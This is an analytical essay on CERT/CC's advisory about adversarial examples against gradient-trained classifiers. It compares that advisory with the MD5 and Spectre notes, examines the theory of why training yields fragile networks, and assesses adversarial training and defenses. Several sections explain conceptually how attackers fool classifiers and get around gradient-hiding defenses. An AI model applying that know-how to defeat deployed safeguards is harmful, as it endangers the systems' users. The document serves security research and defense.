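In the slides, Householder then asks at what stage the developers should have added defenses against airliners, and how harshly we should judge them for not doing so. He concludes that vulnerabilities can arise because the world changes around a system, even if the system stays the same. The idea came from the view from an office at Carnegie Mellon, which often included Air Force tankers flying past the University of Pittsburgh's tower. Construction of the tower began in 1926, 31 years before that type of plane entered service.

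CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability lists "environmental changes" among the possible causes, so a classifier can become vulnerable when the way it is used changes. Spring and colleagues give the example of stickers on stop signs, which exposed no vulnerability in a classifier until self-driving cars relied on it.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the flaw was old news, because an old research result can become a new danger when companies build the method into cars. It works less well for spam filters, which have faced opponents from the beginning. It is also hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's statement that this is "a vulnerability in the algorithm". If the danger comes from combining a system with a particular environment, an advisory should arguably name the combination, as Householder's mock advisory does by addressing one tall building rather than steel frames in general.

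### The MD5 note of 2008

CERT/CC had published notes before on flaws that had no simple patch. One of them, *MD5 vulnerable to collision attacks* (2008), also concerned an algorithm with a flaw that researchers had known about for years. Two different files should almost never have the same MD5 fingerprint, but researchers described a weakness in 1996, produced pairs with matching fingerprints in 2004 and did the same with website certificates in 2005.

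A certificate authority is a company that issues certificates confirming websites' identities. It signs a fingerprint of each certificate. If an attacker prepares two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint and gets the authority to sign the harmless one, the signature is also valid for the other. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, used this method to create a certificate that let them pose as a certificate authority. They announced the attack on 30 December 2008, and CERT/CC published its note on MD5 the next day.

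Under "Solution" in its MD5 note, CERT/CC wrote that it was "currently unaware of a practical solution to this problem", almost the same sentence it used for classifiers 11 years later. But directly below, it told developers, certificate authorities, website owners and users to avoid MD5 "in any capacity". It also suggested inspecting certificates by hand, while admitting that this was error-prone and impractical for most people.

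The note lists three vendors (Microsoft, Mozilla and Verisign), all with the status "unknown", and links to what each had published about the problem. It does not say whether CERT/CC notified them in advance. CERT/CC last revised the page on 21 January 2009, and that version still reports no practical solution.

In practice, the industry could fix the MD5 flaw by switching to another algorithm. Microsoft's *MD5 hash collisions* (2008) described the problem as industry-wide and said Microsoft had already banned MD5 from its new code. Verisign had been planning to phase out MD5 by the end of January 2009. According to Intruder's *CVE-2004-2761*, RapidSSL, the certificate brand involved, switched to another fingerprint algorithm, SHA-1, on 31 December 2008, the day CERT/CC published its note on MD5.

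Secrecy was useful here too, although the basic flaw was public. Microsoft told customers in *Research proves feasibility of collision attacks against MD5* (2008) that their risk had not risen much, because the researchers had withheld the cryptographic details needed to repeat the attack. Sotirov and colleagues did not publish a paper with those details until 11 March 2009, which gave certificate authorities ten weeks to switch away from MD5.

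The main difference between MD5 and gradient descent is that developers could replace MD5 with another algorithm that did the same job. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, and CERT/CC did not tell anyone to stop using gradient descent. MD5 also has a written specification, RFC 1321, from the body that sets internet standards. Anyone can look up whether a certificate uses MD5, and a vendor can say whether its own products are affected, as SUSE did when it listed the flaw as not affecting them.

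### The processor note of 2018

The second precedent is closer in one respect, because it also concerned a design that users could not easily replace. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) describes Spectre and Meltdown, two ways to read data that a processor should keep private. To save time, a modern processor carries out some instructions before checking whether it should. If it should not have, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out the private data by measuring how long the processor takes to fetch different items.

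Unlike the MD5 and classifier flaws, this one was new, and the vendors kept it secret for months. SecurityWeek reported that they learned of it in June 2017, under an embargo set by Google's Project Zero, whose researchers had discovered it. They planned to disclose it on 9 January 2018 but moved the date to 3 January after outsiders noticed that operating-system makers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw.

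The US government was not part of the embargo. Its cybersecurity center learned of the flaws on 3 January, according to US-CERT's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* (2018). Senators at a hearing that July were angry that Intel had reportedly told some customers earlier, including Chinese companies, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Art Manion of CERT/CC, who co-wrote the processor note, called the coordination "reasonably successful" but thought it could have included more vendors and the government, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

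CERT/CC published its note on Meltdown and Spectre on 4 January 2018 and changed its main advice almost at once. The first version, as MacDailyNews (2018) quoted it from a VentureBeat story, said, "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware." Software patches would only mitigate it. By the time VentureBeat's *Only way to fix Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities is to replace CPU* (2018) was updated, CERT/CC had dropped the recommendation to replace hardware and just told users to apply updates. An Intel spokeswoman said that CERT/CC had corrected "some inaccuracies" and that Intel was asking for another change. CERT/CC's own reasons are not in the story. Canada's incident response center, CCIRC, kept replacement in its alert as an option to consider if other measures failed.

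The current text is a compromise. CERT/CC tells users to install updates and warns that many of them slow the computer down. It concedes that replacing processors already in use "is not practical", but advises organizations to consider the flaw when buying new systems. The page lists 46 vendors, of which 36 were affected, three were not and seven had not been classified. CERT/CC last changed it in January 2022, at revision 231.

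So a coordination center can usefully publish a note about a flaw that its readers cannot remove. But the processor flaws had identifiable vendors who could reduce the danger, and the page changed as they did. Owners could also check whether they were exposed, for example with Red Hat's detection scripts. An organization worried about the classifier note had no similar script, and often could not tell which of its products contained a classifier trained by gradient descent.

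### Is a warning without a fix just noise?

Security teams have limited time, and in 2019 the CVE program alone gave them about 20,000 new identifiers to consider. A warning about a flaw that has no patch and affects a huge number of unnamed products could easily waste some of that time. Worse, it might lead people to ignore warnings.

Spring and colleagues write that giving such flaws CVE-IDs could leave everyone knowing which systems are vulnerable, with "nothing for anyone to do about it". They then call this "a bit overly dramatic". An owner can decide that a system is not worth the risk and do without it, or can keep it and limit who can reach it and what it is allowed to do.

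Security teams already work this way with ordinary software. SMB, a protocol for sharing files, has had many vulnerabilities, and a standard precaution is to make it available only on a trusted local network. This doesn't fix SMB's flaws, but it keeps most attackers from reaching them. For a classifier, Spring and colleagues suggest changing the surroundings so that the sensor is unlikely to pick up a hostile pattern, changing the sensor, filtering what reaches the model, or having other software limit the harm when the model is wrong.

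The reply is convincing for someone designing or buying a system. A buyer who has read the note can ask the seller what happens when an attacker deliberately causes the classifier to make a mistake, and can refuse to let the classifier alone decide whether a door opens. The note is less useful to people who already run a finished product. They may not know that it contains a classifier, and Spring and colleagues knew of no public discussion, after 15 years of research, of how to build a machine-learning system that isolates the algorithm from attackers. An administrator given only the general advice to add layers of protection still has to work out which ones.

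The noise objection depends on the audience already knowing about the flaw, and many did not. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, says that too many of the organizations adopting these systems are oblivious to their vulnerabilities, and argues that ordinary disclosure practices could make them more aware. A warning without a patch is still useful to those organizations if it arrives before they buy the system or decide what to connect it to.

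Spring later moved to CISA and put more of the burden on manufacturers, who cannot patch gradient descent either but know where they have used it. Lai and Spring argue in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is a type of software, and that its makers must treat customers' security as a core requirement from the first idea to the end of the product's life.

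## Is gradient descent really the cause?

CERT/CC opens the note's description by stating that the flaw "results from using gradient descent" to determine how a neural network classifies inputs. Taken literally, this is muddled, because gradient descent sets the network's parameters during training and the finished network classifies inputs without it. CERT/CC presumably meant that training a network this way makes it vulnerable.

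That is a claim about cause, and it is easy to confuse with two others. One is that networks trained by gradient descent are vulnerable, which is well established for ordinary networks. The other is that only models trained this way are vulnerable. CERT/CC doesn't say this, but a reader told that a method causes a flaw may well conclude that avoiding the method avoids the flaw.

To show that the training method is the cause, one has to show that some other way of choosing the parameters, with the same data and the same kind of network, gives a classifier that is harder to fool.

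### Classifiers trained in other ways

A decision tree sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, usually about one value at a time, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.4. The training program picks the question that best separates the labels, then does the same within each resulting group. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores the examples and gives a new input the most common label among those closest to it, so it has no real training step. A support vector machine uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, which developers usually find with a specialized solver.

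Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked all three on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They also attacked a neural network and a logistic regression model, which is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. They altered digits to fool one classifier and then tested them on the others. The support vector machine misclassified 91% of the digits designed to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87%.

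The decision tree was the easiest to fool with digits designed for another classifier. It misclassified 47% to 89% of them, depending on which classifier they targeted, while the neural network misclassified 1% to 38%. A vote among all five classifiers still got up to 44% wrong.

Papernot and colleagues could fool the neural network almost every time with digits designed for it, so these figures don't show that it is safe. The comparison is also uneven because they couldn't adjust the strength of their attack on the tree. That attack changed the pictures by only about 1% on average, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on the network, the logistic regression and the support vector machine, so digits designed for the tree had less chance of fooling the other classifiers. The changes in the other attacks were large. Against the neural network, each pixel could move by a quarter of the range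 from black to white. A person would notice this but could still read the digit.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied a more flexible support vector machine, which compares a new input with selected training examples and gives the nearby ones more influence. The gradient descent in the title refers to the attack, which follows the slope of the classifier's score. The training program instead solves a constrained optimization problem.

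Han and Rubinstein's attack worked on handwritten digits and on spam, but its success depended heavily on how quickly a training example's influence faded with distance. When it faded fast, the score was almost flat between examples, and the attack got stuck or went the wrong way. A slightly slower fade raised the success rate sharply. They recommend the fast fade as a defense that doesn't reduce accuracy. That is optimistic, because an attack can fail this way even when an adversarial example is nearby. CERT/CC warns in the note that defenses that only hide the gradient fail once the attacker knows about them.

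The word-weight spam filters that spammers were beating 20 years ago are another example. A developer can set the weights without gradient descent, by counting how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail.

Models trained without gradient descent can be vulnerable too, but gradient descent could still be a cause of the vulnerability in models that use it. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though people who have never smoked also get the disease.

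### Linearity and fragile features

Some networks are vulnerable before training starts. Developers begin with random parameters, and several groups have proved that in certain networks with such parameters, a small change to any given input can flip the output. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) review these proofs in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, but object that trained networks are not random, so the results may not hold after training.

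Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed the fast gradient sign method in 2014, attributed the flaw to linearity. In the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, many tiny changes added up to a large change in the score. Neural networks consist mostly of linear or nearly linear parts, such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Over short distances, a network with thousands of inputs may therefore behave much like that linear classifier. If so, the flaw comes from the model's form and number of inputs, and any method that produced similar weights would produce the same flaw.

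But the weights also determine how small a change can flip the label, and training sets the weights. The linear explanation does not account for why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed the vulnerability to the data. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, they suggested that vulnerability is not necessarily tied to the standard way of training and is "rather a property of the dataset". Photographs contain patterns that people don't notice, which predict the label well but which a tiny change can reverse. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns.

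The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of ten kinds of objects. The researchers altered each training photograph slightly so that a trained network would assign it some target label, then replaced the true label with the target. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labeled "cat". To a person, almost all the new labels were wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on this altered collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

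With randomly chosen target labels, the network got about 63% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In a second version, the target was always the label after the correct one on the list, so everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got about 44% right.

The invisible alterations must therefore have carried information that is also present in real photographs. This would explain why one adversarial example often fools several classifiers, since they all pick up the same fragile patterns. Gradient descent could still be the cause, however, because Ilyas and colleagues used networks trained by gradient descent both to make the alterations and to learn from them. The experiment shows that the fragile patterns are in the data and that such networks use them, but not that networks trained by a different method would use them too.

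### Robust networks that training misses

The best support for CERT/CC's wording is a series of theorems that researchers published after the note. Vardi and colleagues looked for data on which a robust network certainly exists, and asked whether training finds it. They made these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, of any width, and sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1.
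- There are m training inputs with d values each. Each input, seen as an arrow in d dimensions, has length √d, and any two of them are nearly at right angles. This limits m, which can be roughly d at most, and only about √d if the inputs are random.
- Each class contains at least a fixed share of the examples.
- Training uses gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a standard loss function (logistic or exponential). It gets every training example right and then goes on forever.

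Under these conditions, there is a network that classifies every training input correctly and whose predicted label stays the same unless the input moves by a distance on the order of √d. No classifier could be more robust here, because the inputs are only about that far apart. Gradient flow instead converges to a network where a change on the order of √(d/m) flips the predicted label of every training input.

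Vardi and colleagues give a simple example, to which we have added numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 training inputs with 10,000 values each. Each input has the value 100 in one position, different for every input, and 0 everywhere else. Half are labeled +1 and half −1. A robust network has one neuron for each input, which outputs 0 until the value in that input's position passes 50, then rises linearly to 1 at 100. No change of length less than 50 can flip a label.

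If we halve the weights and remove the thresholds, each neuron still outputs 1 when its value is 100, so the network still classifies every training input correctly. But every neuron now responds to any positive value, however small. An attacker can take an input labeled +1 and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 places that belong to −1 inputs. Each of those neurons outputs 0.0004, but together they contribute −2, and the total drops from 1 to −1. The length of this change is about 2.8, compared with the 50 that the robust network could withstand.

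Training favors networks of the second kind because their parameters are smaller. Earlier work had established that once gradient flow gets every example right, the parameters go on growing forever but their proportions settle down. They settle at a point that meets the standard first-order conditions, known as the KKT conditions, for a solution to this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

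Here f is the network's output before it becomes a label, so the aim is to find the smallest parameters that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Mathematicians call this maximizing the margin. In a linear classifier, it pushes the boundary as far as possible from the examples, which makes the classifier robust. Vardi and colleagues showed that in a network with a hidden layer, it can produce a classifier that isn't robust.

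Their proof uses only the KKT conditions, so it doesn't have to follow the course of training. The conditions imply that each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs and, given the near-right angles, that every training input gets an output of exactly 1 or −1. The proof then changes an input labeled +1 by subtracting a small multiple of every +1 input and adding the same multiple of every −1 input. This cannot strengthen the signal to any neuron that raises the output, and it strengthens the signal to the neurons that lower it. Some of those may have been inactive, but the conditions limit how far below their thresholds they can be, so a small part of the change is enough to activate them. The rest lowers the output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or less.

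The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on every training input and on every network that gradient flow might reach. This fits attackers' experience that one perturbation often works on many inputs and against several networks.

The theorem applies only when there are fewer training examples than input values per example, which is unusual, and it covers only attacks on the training examples themselves. In experiments on random data, Vardi and colleagues went beyond the first limit, using up to about 30,000 examples with 1,000 values each. A single small change still flipped at least 92% of the examples, and networks of 100 and 8,000 neurons were about equally easy to fool. But the researchers trained the networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which is far longer than anybody trains a product. In a survey from the same year, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning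 Algorithms* (2022), Vardi still called it unclear why gradient methods tend to learn fragile networks when robust ones exist.

### Networks that learn averages

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed two of these limits by assuming that the data come in clusters. For example, a classifier with the labels "animal" and "vehicle" might have data with separate clusters for cats, dogs, trucks and ships. The theorem assumes k clusters whose centers are nearly at right angles to each other. The training set can be much larger than d, and the theorem covers new inputs as well as training examples.

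Even when the network has far more parameters than it needs, gradient flow converges here to networks that classify almost all new inputs correctly. But a change to the input on the order of √(d/k) flips almost all of those classifications, while a network with one neuron for each cluster would withstand any change up to √d/8. If the clusters are tight, even a nearest-neighbor classifier is robust on the same data. The causal claim needs comparisons like this, in which the data stay the same and only the method of building the classifier changes. The result also depends heavily on the data, since Papernot and colleagues could fool nearest-neighbor classifiers too on handwritten digits.

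The proof by Frei and colleagues connects the linear explanation with the one based on training. A network with one neuron per cluster reacts only to changes in the direction of the input's cluster. The trained network reacts to changes in all k cluster directions at once, as a linear classifier would. Its nonlinear parts could keep the clusters separate, but gradient flow doesn't train them to do so.

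*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) argued that this happens because each neuron learns the average of all the clusters with the same label. In the example, a neuron would learn an "average animal" instead of a cat or a dog. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) then proved this for gradient descent with ordinary steps and a finite training time. The average is good enough to tell animals from vehicles, but it only weakly matches any particular animal, so a modest change to the input, directed against the average, changes the classifier's answer.

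The average is also a good example of what Ilyas and colleagues meant by a predictive but fragile feature. The individual clusters are sturdier features in the same data, but in this setting training produces a classifier that relies on the average.

Li and colleagues' proof relies on strong assumptions, including cluster centers at exact right angles, very small initial parameters and a number of inputs that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that would be around ten billion inputs, ignoring the formula's unknown constant. In their experiment, the neurons still learned averages with ten clusters and only 3,072 inputs, so the effect probably depends less on extreme numbers than the proof does.

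### When gradient descent finds a robust classifier

The remedy that CERT/CC recommends in the note, adversarial training, is also a form of gradient descent. The developer changes only what the program minimizes. Instead of the loss on each example x, it is the worst loss that an attacker could cause with a change δ no larger than ε:

min_θ E_{x,y} max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(f(θ, x + δ), y)

In each round, the program runs an attack to find a bad δ, then uses gradient descent to adjust θ. According to CERT/CC, this makes the model significantly harder to attack. That does not fit well with calling the flaw "a vulnerability in the algorithm". Unlike a program that relies on MD5, a network trained by gradient descent can be more or less robust depending on the training objective its developers choose.

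Better labels can also help. Li and colleagues proved that when each training input is labeled with its cluster instead of just its class, gradient descent learns the individual clusters and gives a classifier about as robust as the data allow. Accuracy alone doesn't explain this robustness, because they also constructed a fragile network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, and gradient descent doesn't arrive at it. Gradient descent's bias toward some solutions over others, which hurt robustness with two labels, therefore improves it with k cluster labels.

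They tested this on real pictures by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A network trained on all ten labels and then used to tell the two groups apart was more robust than one trained on the two group labels. They got the same result when separating odd from even digits in MNIST. More detailed labels don't eliminate the problem, though, since the neural network that Papernot and colleagues fooled almost every time had been trained on all ten digit labels.

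The design of the network also matters. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025), the cluster centers have length 1 and are at right angles, so any two are √2 apart. No classifier can reliably withstand changes of half that distance, about 0.71. With 20 clusters, changes of about 1/√20, or 0.22, can fool an ordinary ReLU network. Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a variant that responds much less to inputs pointing away from the neuron's direction. They proved that gradient flow then produces a classifier with robustness close to the 0.71 limit, without training on any adversarial examples.

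In the experiment with 20 clusters, robustness depended on the model's design: a deeper ReLU network, a network with another common type of neuron (tanh) and a linear classifier all failed to become robust. The proof also requires every neuron to clearly lean toward one cluster at the start. Random initial parameters don't satisfy this condition, although they worked in the experiments.

Gradient descent can move toward the right answer but not reach it in a reasonable time. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyzes a network with two neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, halfway between them. Gradient descent moves the boundary toward 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.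 Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to be faster, but they proved the result only for this tiny one. The result is also a reason for caution about the theorems of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues. Those theorems describe where training ends up after an infinite time, but real training stops much earlier.

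### How the claim should read

Nobody has proved how much of the vulnerability of a real image or speech classifier comes from its training method. The theorems cover small networks and simplified data, which the researchers chose so that a robust classifier would exist. Min and Vidal mention proofs that no robust classifier exists for some other kinds of data, in which case changing the training method cannot help. A robust classifier probably does exist for photographs, since people can still recognize the altered ones.

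The sentence in the note would be accurate if it read, "Neural networks trained in the usual way, by gradient descent on unaltered examples, are generally vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their inputs, and so are many other classifiers." To address the cause, CERT/CC could add that the training method contributes to the flaw in some cases, together with the data, the labels and the design of the network.

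The difference matters because a company that believed the original wording might replace its neural network with a decision tree and wrongly consider the problem solved.

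## Do the defenses the note recommends work?

Adversarial training, which CERT/CC recommends in the note, makes attacks measurably harder, but a persistent attacker still has a good chance of succeeding. The advice to add layers of protection is sensible, but so general that its value depends on what the owner builds. CERT/CC dismisses defenses that clean up the input or hide the gradient, mostly with good reason, and does not mention defenses that come with a mathematical proof.

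### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training aims to minimize the worst loss that an attacker could cause with a change no larger than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as a min-max problem. The "max" is an inner loop that attacks the network as it currently stands, and the "min" is an outer loop that trains the network on the results. For the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used color values from 0 to 255 and an ε of 8. One round of training goes like this:

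1. The program takes a batch of training pictures and shifts every color value by a random amount, up to 8 either way.
2. It calculates, for each value, which direction of change would increase the loss for the correct label, and moves the value by 2 in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, the program moves it back to the limit.
4. It does steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
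5. It takes one ordinary step of gradient descent on θ, using the altered pictures with their correct labels.

Suppose a color value is 100 and the random shift takes it to 97. If a higher value always increases the loss, the attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), moves it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, and then holds it at 108 for the last two steps. The fast gradient sign method is the same attack with a single large step.

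Step 5 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although the worst alteration depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true worst case. Neither condition holds for a real network and a seven-step attack. The shortcut still worked in experiments by Mądry and colleagues, where the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

The inner loop matters most, because a network trained against a weak attack learns to resist only weak attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at a large ε, the network learned to handle that method's narrow range of changes and had no resistance to PGD. To check PGD itself, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures, and it reached almost the same loss every time. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no other attack using gradients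 would do much better.

### How robust are the best classifiers?

In the original experiments, a network trained this way correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 45.8% of pictures altered by the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. With ordinary training, the same network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. The defense did much better on handwritten digits, where accuracy under attack was 89.3% even though the attack could change each pixel's brightness by up to 30% of the range from black to white.

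Results from different papers used to be hard to compare because researchers chose their own attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench now tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an input, and one uses only the model's outputs. The table gives scores from the April 2026 leaderboard and, for ImageNet, from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026). ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

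| Classifier | ε | Correct, unaltered | Correct, under attack | Correct answers the attack overturns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100, best entry | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |
| ImageNet, best entry | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% |

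This is real progress, and it has come largely from larger models and training sets. The best CIFAR-10 entry was trained with 300 million synthetic images added to a set of 50,000. The ImageNet record is probably higher than the table shows, because *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a very large model trained on a web-scale collection of images beat the previous record by 11.4 points. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

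For a security team, an attack success rate of 21% is still high, because an attacker who doesn't care which picture gets through can try several. If each attempt has a 21% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give the attacker about a 70% chance of at least one success.

The figures also cover only the kind of change the developers trained against, a small shift in every color value. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) pointed out that such training gives limited protection against attacks limited in other ways. A later benchmark tried nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the models' accuracy against the worst of these attacks was below random guessing. Of the attacks CERT/CC cites, only the one on speech recognition is the kind the leaderboard tests.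 Developers could also train against patches or stickers, but only if they anticipated those attacks.

### What it costs

Adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each of the seven attack steps needs a gradient calculation for every batch and the training step needs one more. The network also needs to be bigger. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, even when ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Their main CIFAR-10 network was ten times as wide as the usual one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the difference in computation as "even more extreme" when the larger network is included.

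Researchers have found ways to save some of that computation, and *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) is one of many papers on the problem. The three entries that RobustBench describes as focusing on fast adversarial training score 43% to 45% under attack, which is about as good as the original method but far behind the current best.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or similar design. On average, the adversarially trained models' accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, with ε as in the table. For about half of the models, Bunzel used a similar design because nobody had published an ordinary model's score for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14 points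 and the other two hardly change.

Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on normal inputs depends on how often attacks come. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks are right on average on 87.5% of normal inputs and 53.4% of attacks. An ordinary network that is right on 95% of normal inputs and always wrong under attack would still make fewer mistakes overall unless attacks made up more than about 12% of all inputs. With the best current entry, the break-even point drops below 2%. This comparison counts all mistakes equally, which a bank or an airport would not do. A photo app that mislabels a dog has little reason to use the defense, but a face-recognition gate might.

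CERT/CC mentions none of this in the note, so a reader could conclude that adversarial training has no drawbacks beyond the effort it takes. But CERT/CC correctly warns that the training does not guarantee a safe model.

### Defenses that hid the gradient

CERT/CC calls adversarial training "the only well-tested defense" against these attacks. It rejects defenses that rely on pre-processing the data or "simply obfuscating the gradient", because they fail against an adversary who knows about them. Two studies are the main evidence for this.

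Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of robustness against attackers with full access. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, so that an attack following the slope of the loss got lost. The adversarial examples were still there. Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which this happened, and a way around each:

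- **Shattered gradients.** Suppose a filter rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network gets the picture. Changing a value from 100 to 101 then has no effect, so the calculated slope is 0 and the attack has no direction to follow. The attacker runs the filter normally to get the network's answer, but calculates the slope as if the filter did nothing. This is a good approximation, because the filtered picture looks much like the original.
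- **Random gradients.** Some defenses randomly resize or alter each picture, so the slope is different every time. The attacker calculates it for many random versions and uses the average.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** Some defenses clean the picture by running it through another network again and again. The slope through such a long calculation comes out enormous or close to 0. The attacker searches only among pictures that the cleaning leaves unchanged, so that the cleaning drops out of the calculation.

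Six of the seven defenses left the classifier with at most 9% accuracy under attack when tested without the adversarial training that some of their inventors had added. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, left it with 55%. The two defenses that did not hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues left the classifier with 47% accuracy.

After that, researchers took more care to test their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included such a test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then circumvented all 13 defenses they took from recent leading conferences, as described in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). CERT/CC cites this paper, which came out a month before the note.

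Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. The inventors of the defenses had often reused an attack that broke somebody else's defense, without adapting it to their own. Some had set the attack to maximize a quantity that had little to do with misclassification, so even a perfect search could have failed. Others had stopped the search too early, or attacked a complicated defense as a whole when attacking one weak component would have been enough. In most cases the defended classifier ended up no better than an undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues chose each of the 13 defenses to illustrate a different idea, so the defenses were not a random sample, but they were chosen before the results were known. Tramèr and colleagues also told the inventors before publishing, which is unusual in the field. All but one group replied, and all that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

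These results also weaken CERT/CC's advice to test models against known attacks. Failing such a test proves that a model has a problem, but Tramèr and colleagues stress that nobody can fully automate an adaptive attack, so a model may pass only because its defense is unusual.

A standard test can overstate how well a defense works, as it did for one of the 13 defenses. This defense keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to 0, so that tiny changes to the input make the results jump around. On RobustBench, a network with this defense scores 18.5% under AutoAttack, but 7.4% when two of AutoAttack's attacks are run with more restarts. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the score of a different network with the same defense to 0.16%, even though it had also been adversarially trained. Networks of that size with adversarial training alone score around 50% on the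 leaderboard. The extra defense had probably spoiled the training, because the inner loop of adversarial training needs a useful gradient, just as an attacker does.

### Was the rejection too broad?

Later evidence mostly supports CERT/CC. According to *Auto-ART*, when the inventors of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models, they found less robustness than the original papers had claimed in almost all cases, often by more than 10 points. Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs that a defense hides the gradient, such as a one-step attack beating a multi-step one, and other researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defenses that inject random noise into the network. They argue that the absence of the signs is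 not proof, because some defenses hide the gradient without showing them.

The leaderboard has a more recent example. MeanSparse (2024) is an extra operation that developers can add to a network after adversarial training. It seemed to improve three of the best networks, until somebody attacked them with the method that Athalye and colleagues had devised for shattered gradients:

| Network | Alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
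|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the network did slightly worse with the addition than without it. Bunzel still gives 75.28% as the top CIFAR-10 score. The best ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% is an AutoAttack score, so it may be too high for the same reason.

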